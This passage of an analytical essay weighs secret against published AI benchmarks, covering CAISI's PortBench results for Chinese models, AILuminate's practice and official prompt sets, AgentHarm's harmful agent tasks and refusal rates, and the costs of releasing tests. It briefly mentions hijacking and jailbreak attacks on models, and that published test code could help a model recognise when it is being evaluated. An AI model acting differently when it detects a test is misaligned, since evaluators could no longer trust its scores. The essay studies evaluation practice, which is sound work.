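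In *the demonization of deepseek*, the developer Eric Hartford called that evaluation a "Hit Piece". He accepted its data but attacked its framing, and pointed out that it contained no evidence of malicious code or backdoors in DeepSeek's models. Publishing every test item would not have answered his complaint, which is about how officials interpreted the results.

The Hacker News commenter described a more technical source of bias, in which a tester overlooks faults in some models' runs but not others'. Suppose two models would each pass 60 of 100 tasks, but a faulty setup ruins 10 of each model's runs. If staff notice the faults for only one model and repeat its ruined runs, that model will score about 60% and the other about 54%. This gap can arise without any dishonesty, even when the published settings are the same for both models. Readers would need the transcripts, or at least the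 rule for repeating runs, to detect the problem.

Some of CAISI's other findings make it less likely that the result was rigged. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs, although in 2025 it had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's. It also reported that none of 31 public hijacking attacks had worked on GLM-5.2. An agency interested only in promoting American products could have left these findings out, but they don't show that the PortBench scores are right.

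CAISI describes CTF-Archive as public, so the commenter was also wrong to count the hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, among CAISI's private benchmarks. DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on that test, so at least part of the gap between them doesn't depend on hidden items. DeepSeek's score is weaker evidence, though, because CAISI ran it on only some of the 285 challenges and used a statistical model to estimate the result for the full set.

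A second government's involvement can make a result easier to believe. In July 2026, UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can exploit known software flaws, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. Britain is an American ally, but its institute has less reason than CAISI to promote American companies. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the institutes kept the American models anonymous. This undid some of the benefit, because other researchers can repeat Kimi K3's part of the test but don't know which models to compare it with.

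### How far CAISI's answers go

CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. If so, it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. But CAISI doesn't point to a dated public record that would let readers confirm the commitment. DeepSeek gave no similar assurance about the benchmarks in its own report. CAISI's commitment also doesn't cover how it presents the results. Its chart contrasting its findings with DeepSeek's shows the benchmarks on which DeepSeek lagged, although CAISI's overall rating uses the full set.

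CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly. This is good evidence that the model itself was working. But it is least informative about the kind of test in dispute, because GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions and PortBench requires an agent to write a complete program. The closest available check on CAISI's agent setup is SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI's score for DeepSeek was more than 6 points below the company's own.

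CAISI's best answer to doubts about its hidden tests is to publish its settings. It names the agent software, which comes with Inspect, and gives the token budgets. It ran DeepSeek with the developer's recommended settings. Since DeepSeek's weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests under nearly the same conditions. If they got similar scores, readers would have more reason to trust CAISI's work on the hidden tests, though this would not reveal a fault confined to PortBench.

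### What CAISI has disclosed since

In May, CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench and, "in the near future", a fuller account of its rating method. Neither appears to be public as of early December 2026. NIST's statistical guidance covers related methods, but it can't be the promised account because it came out before the V4 Pro evaluation.

NIST's 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, released on 17 July, contains more detail. CAISI added standard errors, gave the full definition of its token budget again and explained how it draws trend lines. Each country's line uses only models that beat all of that country's earlier ones, starting with OpenAI's o1. CAISI also disclosed that it tested American models through commercial interfaces and Chinese models on its own servers. For the ability tests, it had the American companies' external safeguards switched off so that refusals would not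 lower the models' scores.

The standard errors are useful because readers can check them. CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified has 489 tasks, so a score of 73.6% should have a standard error of about 2.0 points. CAISI reports 2.8 for DeepSeek, which would fit about 250 tasks. It may have run DeepSeek on only half of the test or calculated the error differently, and an outsider can now ask about the discrepancy.

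CAISI also published PortBench's scoring rule, which is the maximum percentage of hidden checks that the rewritten program passes. DeepSeek's 44% is still unclear, because every program might have passed 44% of its checks, or 44% of the programs might have passed every check and the rest none. The difference would matter a great deal to a company choosing a model for this work. As CAISI describes it, the rating method requires each task to be marked right or wrong, and CAISI has not explained how it fits partial scores into that method. It also has not published the number of tasks, the programming languages or a sample item.

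PortBench matters more in July than it did in May because the GLM-5.2 results don't include ARC-AGI-2, leaving PortBench as the only hidden ability test. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disputed this by pointing to PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Z.ai can't examine the hidden tasks to argue that they are unfair or badly marked.

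### Mistakes in the test itself

A hidden test may contain errors that an outsider would have caught. Suppose a share *e* of the bread items have faulty rubrics that reject every correct reply. A model that diagnoses a share *p* of loaves correctly then scores (1 − *e*)*p*. If 30% of the rubrics are faulty, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 63%, and one that is right 80% scores 56%. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 7.

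In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Five months earlier, it had recommended the test as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had not built SWE-bench Pro, but could audit it because it had access to the tasks. The estimate gave developers who had relied on the scores a reason to re-examine them.

Outsiders can't read most of FrontierMath's problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced a corrected version, after errors had turned up in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 had been in use for 11 months, during which a mathematician who doubted a published score couldn't check most of the problems behind it. Past scores may have changed by much less than the 42% figure suggests, because an error in a problem doesn't always make its answer wrong.

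Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it for faults. Developers used SWE-bench Verified for well over a year before OpenAI published its audit, although they all had access to the tasks. Epoch also corrected its own test, which was mostly private. But users of a private test depend on its owner to look for faults and admit to them, whereas anyone can find a fault in a public test.

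The rating method can help an owner with the search. If θ and δ describe the results well, stronger models should pass each item more often than weaker ones. An item that the best models fail and mediocre ones pass is worth checking, because the best models may be giving a correct answer that the rubric rejects. NIST notes that estimates of item difficulty can reveal problems of this kind in how a benchmark was built. The institute could then ask a baker who had not written the item to mark the replies without seeing the rubric.

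PortBench is less likely to have a wrong answer key than a test that relies on experts' opinions, because the original program shows what the new one should do. Its checks could still reject a working program over something trivial, such as an extra space in the output, and only CAISI could notice the mistake.

### Test makers with something to gain

Private companies also run hidden tests, and money can influence their results much as politics might influence a government's. Truong and colleagues, citing Bansal and Maini's *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), warn about firms that both build a benchmark and evaluate models with it. Many of these firms also sell access or consulting to the companies they test, so they may be tempted to shape the benchmark to favour paying clients.

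A hidden test can favor one company's model even if nobody leaks a question. Suppose a firm employs 50 bakers to write practice problems, sells the problems to one AI company as training data, and later asks the same bakers to write a hidden test. The client's model has learned how these bakers describe a loaf and what they usually think made it turn out that way. This gives it an advantage over an equally good model trained on other people's problems, even though the firm could truthfully say that no client had seen the test.

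Truong and colleagues want test makers to disclose who defines a benchmark and how they choose its components, because a reader who knew about the sale could allow for it. Disclosure is harder to use when the whole test is private, because the reader learns that the test may be biased but can't check the items for bias.

Government testers don't have paying clients to please, and Truong and colleagues rate NIST's face recognition tests highly for trust, describing them as government-backed and neutral. NIST earned that reputation by testing many competing companies on the same hidden photographs, with no obvious favourite among them. CAISI is part of the same agency, but its reports on Chinese models compare a national rival with companies that its own department promotes, so the reputation of the face tests doesn't automatically extend to it. CAISI would gain more credibility from publishing,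 just as prominently, an evaluation in which an American model did badly on PortBench than from reporting another Chinese model's low score.

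## Publishing some parts of a test and holding back others

CAISI could make PortBench more credible by publishing some of its tasks, but it could no longer rely on those tasks to judge new models. There are several ways to release part of a test, and they differ most in what they give a follower developer, which needs enough material to find and fix its model's faults.

| Design | What a follower developer gets | What stays protected | How it tends to fail |
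|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everything needed to run and mark the test | Nothing | Contamination and teaching to the test |
| Practice items with a hidden scoring set | Realistic items to study and repeat | The items behind the official scores | Developers learn the writers' habits, which raises scores on both sets |
| Public design with private content | An account of the skill and how the test measures it | Items, answers and marking points | The follower has nothing to run |
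| Release after retirement | Complete but older tests | The current test | The follower waits, and dangerous items remain dangerous |
| Rotating items | A steady supply of retired items | The items now in use | The money for new items runs out, or their difficulty drifts |
| Generated items | A program that writes unlimited practice items | The items in the official run | Models learn the template |
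| Sample transcripts | A few worked cases with their marks | The other items | The sample misses rare faults |
| Access on request | Whatever the owner agrees to share | Items, from everyone else | Recipients leak copies, or the owner turns away small companies |
| Full secrecy | A score at most | Everything | Nobody outside can find mistakes |

### Private questions and a public design

Truong and colleagues want test makers to hide the content of a test and publish its design, as the College Board does with the SAT. Hiding the questions prevents a model from scoring well by recall. As an example of recall, they cite an early check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Publishing the design lets outsiders judge whether a test measures what its owner claims without seeing the hidden questions. They might notice,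 for instance, that a supposed test of general intelligence consists mostly of programming.

Truong and colleagues also discuss two positions that reject this compromise. Advocates of full openness argue that any hidden part can conceal bias and favours whoever has privileged access, and they would deal with contamination by continually adding new items. Stanford's HELM is close to fully open. It publishes its prompts, the models' replies and its scoring scripts, but withholds some medical items to protect patients. When UK AISI released Inspect Evals, Allaire gave a more practical argument for openness, saying that organisations had been building the same tests separately, which duplicated work and left the code without peer review.

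Advocates of full secrecy argue that models can memorise so much that any disclosure invites gaming, and they consider an ungamed score more important than reproducibility. Scale AI leans this way with its SEAL leaderboards. It doesn't publish the questions, and it excludes models that may already have been exposed to them through an interface.

Both positions have practical problems. Adding new items works only while somebody pays for them, and scores are unreliable between a leak and the next batch. If the whole test is secret, the owner has to find every mistake, as happened with most of FrontierMath. Publishing the design and keeping the content private reduces both problems, but it does little to help developers test their own models. The bakery software company could read a full account of the failed-loaf test and still not know which loaves its assistant gets wrong. It would have to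 write its own questions, and it has nobody to write them.

Truong and colleagues recognise that companies use evaluations internally to guide their work, but their recommendations are mainly about scores that other people will rely on. They do describe an arrangement that would help. On the competition site Kaggle, entrants get feedback on one set of data while they work, and a hidden set decides the final ranking.

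### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

MLCommons uses a similar split for AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives harmful replies to prompts in 12 categories, from violent crime to specialised advice on subjects such as health and finance. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Developers use the practice set to look for faults. MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it for published grades. It can also move reserve prompts into the official set to check for overfitting.

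MLCommons describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public, but with version 1.0 it released only a tenth of them under an open licence, and developers had to ask for the rest.

MLCommons also keeps its marking system secret. The system uses several language models to check whether each reply breaks the rules, and MLCommons doesn't disclose exactly which models it uses or how it combines their results. A developer with a copy of the system could use it to check every reply from its own model and block those that would be marked as breaking the rules. The developer's model would then get a perfect score even if the system had missed some harmful replies.

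The practice prompts are less useful because the marking system is private, so a company can't mark its model's replies exactly as MLCommons would. The online practice test described in MLCommons' *Technical Users* reduces this problem by applying the private marking system to about half of the full prompt set. MLCommons doesn't let companies publish practice results, so they can't advertise a score on prompts they may have trained on.

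A company can also use the published grading rule to estimate its model's grade. MLCommons compares each model with a reference, the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. If the reference gives harmful replies to 2% of prompts, a model with a rate of 1% or less earns "Very Good", one between 1% and 3% earns "Good", and one at 6% or more earns "Poor". "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1% or less, regardless of the reference's rate.

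The two prompt sets are large enough to detect fairly small amounts of overfitting. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 2% of the practice prompts and 3% of the official ones. With 12,000 prompts in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points, so a gap of one point is very unlikely to be chance. Each set has only 1,000 prompts per hazard category, so within a single category the standard error rises to 0.7 points and the same gap would be weak evidence. Ghosh and colleagues consider marking errors the largest source of uncertainty in a grade, but those errors should affect both sets about equally.

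Drawing both sets from one pool makes them similar in difficulty, but it also means the same three main suppliers wrote both. As with the two halves of the bread test, training on one set may raise scores on the other and hide the overfitting. MLCommons could guard against this by keeping one supplier's prompts out of the practice set, though it would have to check whether they were harder or easier than the others.

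MLCommons also has rules against gaming. A developer may not tune its model to refuse whole topics because they appear in the test, and the system it advertises must be the one MLCommons tested. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. However, MLCommons relies partly on developers' own declarations to check compliance, so a dishonest company might avoid detection.

### How AgentHarm's two parts compared

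AgentHarm, the test of harmful agent tasks that xAI ran on its Grok models, also has a hidden part. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) describe 110 harmful scenarios with four versions each, making 440 tasks. The team, which included staff from UK AISI and the company Gray Swan AI, set aside 44 tasks for tuning, assigned 264 to a public test and kept 132 private.

The public part contains tasks, simulated tools and marking rules that others can use to repeat the test. In September 2024, running GPT-4o on it usually cost $1 to $4. The researchers have never sent the private tasks to a public interface, and they planned to use them only on models they could run without the developer logging the prompts. This protects the tasks, but the researchers can't use them to test a model that is available only through its developer's ordinary service.

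The researchers ran seven models on both parts. The harm score measures how much of the harmful tasks a model completed, so lower is better. These results are from direct requests, with no attempt to get round the models' safeguards.

| Model | Harm score, public | Harm score, private | Refusals, public | Refusals, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 65.5% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 64.9% | 22.0% | 17.4% |
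| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 45.3% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 12.8% | 83.7% | 72.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.7% | 26.1% | 76.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4% | 15.8% | 85.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 12.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% |

The harm scores match fairly well, averaging 33% on the public tasks and 35% on the private ones. The refusal rates match less well. All four Claude models refused the private tasks less often, by 12 to 19 points, although their harm scores hardly changed. Some of their replies may not have counted as refusals but still failed to complete the task.

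The developers had no published copy of the public tasks to train on before their release, so these gaps probably come from chance or from differences between the tasks. They are a useful baseline. If a new Claude model refused public tasks 12 percentage points more often than private ones, that alone would be poor evidence that it had trained on the public ones. UK AISI would need to know whether the gap had grown since 2024, and would do better to compare harm scores, because those matched more closely at the start.

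The private part can detect only large effects. Its 132 tasks probably come from 33 scenarios, and a model that refuses one version of a scenario will often refuse the others. If all four versions of a scenario always had the same result, the standard error of Claude 3 Opus's refusal gap would be about 9 points, and the model's 18.5-point gap would be borderline statistically significant.

Later users also need to check which version of the test they have. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes AgentHarm as having 176 tasks from 44 scenarios in 8 categories of harm, but the original paper lists 264 public tasks and 11 categories. A new score may therefore be based on different tasks from the 2024 results.

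### Releasing items later or a few at a time

If an institute releases a test after retiring it, the questions may still be hard enough to be useful to a follower. But the follower might have needed them before its last release, and the institute can keep postponing publication. Announcing the publication date in advance would help. Truong and colleagues note that NIST often keeps its face recognition data secret even after an evaluation, so that every company competes on equal terms.

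Rotation spreads the release over time. Suppose the institute scores models on 100 bread items, and every three months it publishes the oldest 25 and replaces them with new ones. Followers get 100 items a year, and no item stays in use for more than a year. If the new 25 are 8 points harder than the ones they replace, an unchanged model's score falls by 2 points. The institute can separate this effect from a real decline by comparing results on the 75 items it kept.

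Rotation also takes continual work. MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) lists the requirements, including a way to detect stale prompts, reserve prompts ready for use, and checks that the new set still covers every hazard.

A program can generate new items if it can also calculate the answers. For example, it could ask how much water a dough needs, varying the amount of flour and the hydration (the weight of water as a share of the flour's weight). With 500 grams of flour and 72% hydration, the answer is 360 grams. The institute could give followers the program and keep private only the numbers used in the official run. A model might learn the template, but here that would mean learning the calculation. This method works much less well for the sunken loaf, because no formula gives the right diagnosis.

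CAISI suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks, so that readers can check how a test was run, while preserving a held-out set. CAISI itself learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had left access on. After programmers found that models could look up later repairs in the software's change records, they also used public transcripts to assess how much this had affected the benchmark's leaderboard.

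The institute could publish full records for 20 of its 100 final bread items, chosen at random so that it can't pick flattering ones. If 10 of the 100 items have faulty rubrics, the sample has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. If only one item is faulty, the chance is 20%. The institute would have to replace the 20 items after publishing them. For evaluators who can't share any transcripts, CAISI recommends publishing the test settings and the method used to review transcripts.

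Access on request can give a follower as much as full publication does, but any recipient might leak its copy. If each of 50 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the test in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 39%. An owner that limits access to reduce this risk will probably favour organisations it knows, which puts an obscure company of twelve people at a disadvantage. The owner could instead run the test on the company's model and describe the faults it finds. Double-blind testing on protected hardware would also avoid handing over the items, but a small company would find it difficult to arrange at present.

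### What publication costs

An institute deciding whether to publish has to compare the testing that followers would gain with the information it would lose about the models it must judge. It also has to allow for replacing the test sooner. The comparison can be written as:

monthly benefit of publishing = *F* − *I* − *C* × (1/*P* − 1/*H*)

*F* is the monthly value of the extra testing by followers, and *I* is the monthly value of the information the institute loses. *C* is the cost of a replacement test. *P* is the number of months a published test stays useful to the institute, and *H* is the number of months a hidden test does.

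The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a test costs £500,000 and lasts 24 months if the institute hides it, or 9 months if it publishes it. The hidden test costs about £21,000 a month and the public one about £56,000. Publishing therefore costs about £35,000 more a month, before counting any loss of information.

If the publication leads 25 follower developers to test their models properly, the extra cost is about £1,400 a month for each, which would be cheap compared with each company writing its own test. If it leads only two to do so, the cost is about £17,000 a month for each. The cost per developer depends heavily on how many change their behaviour, and there is little evidence on that.

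The two lifetimes are also hard to estimate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines whether public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones, but its sample has 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones, too few for a reliable estimate of how much longer a hidden test lasts. Secrecy is worth less if general progress would soon make the hidden test too easy anyway. In the invented example, if that happens after 12 months, the extra cost of publishing falls from £35,000 a month to about £14,000.

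The formula treats the loss of information as a monthly average, but the loss may come all at once. Suppose developers start training on the published test in month 6, and the institute doesn't notice until month 9. It could wrongly reassure a minister about a model released during those three months. If the institute only then starts writing a replacement, and that takes six months, it will have no reliable test until month 15. An institute that publishes a test should therefore start on the replacement almost immediately.

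A practice set can reduce the cost. Suppose the institute keeps the original test hidden and spends another £150,000 on realistic practice items for followers. Developers learn something about the official test from these items, so the official test lasts 18 months instead of 24. The total of £650,000 then comes to about £36,000 a month, which is £15,000 more than full secrecy and £19,000 less than full publication.

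### How the answer differs by material

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jay, writing as head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, suggested that before open-sourcing an evaluation, its makers ask whether they would accept frontier AI companies training on it or working to raise their scores on it. Jay thought the answer might be no for advanced mathematics, and questioned whether the knowledge gained from such a test was worth it, but thought test makers might want companies to train on an evaluation of moral reasoning under uncertainty.

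The question is useful because it covers how training affects the model itself, which people can overlook when they discuss contamination. A test maker who answers yes will still need a different test to measure that effect.

Software is the easiest part of a test to publish. Publishing a framework such as Inspect hardly shortens its useful life, so the replacement cost in the formula is close to zero. Its code could help a model recognise when it is being tested, but the AI Security Institute can reduce this risk by varying the test environment. In autumn 2026, the institute released Transect, a tool for following what an agent did during a test, and optstop, a tool for reducing the computing power tests use. At the same time, it described new security measures for its evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

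For items on common harms, such as fraud and harassment, the answer to Jay's question is usually favourable, as long as the models still help with harmless requests. Replacements can also be quick to produce. The data company Toloka says in *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons* that it delivered 12,000 prompts for AILuminate in six weeks. If a replacement set cost £50,000 in the invented example, publishing would add only about £3,500 a month. The institute can publish a large practice set and hold back a separate set to check whether the improvement extends to new requests.

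Items on dangerous subjects are different because training on them may teach a model the ability the institute fears. The formula also leaves out the harm people could do with some of the material, even after the institute retires the test. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that, in one early round of tests, UK AISI gave five models more than 600 private questions on biology and chemistry. The published result was that three of the models did about as well as human experts who had web search and up to an hour to answer. A follower couldn't use that result to test its own model, and would have to rely on public proxy questions or a specialist.

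The case for secrecy is strongest for the current high-stakes set, which an institute uses to judge the most capable new models, even when the items are harmless. Suppose six such models come out each year and a replacement test takes six months to write. If the institute published the current set and developers trained on it before a replacement was ready, about three models could appear without a reliable test. Few followers would gain much from publication, because most of their models are not yet near the level the test is meant to detect. The institute can still publish the design and the results. If it expects the set to last 24 months and starts writing the replacement by month 18, it can release the harmless items when the new test comes into use.
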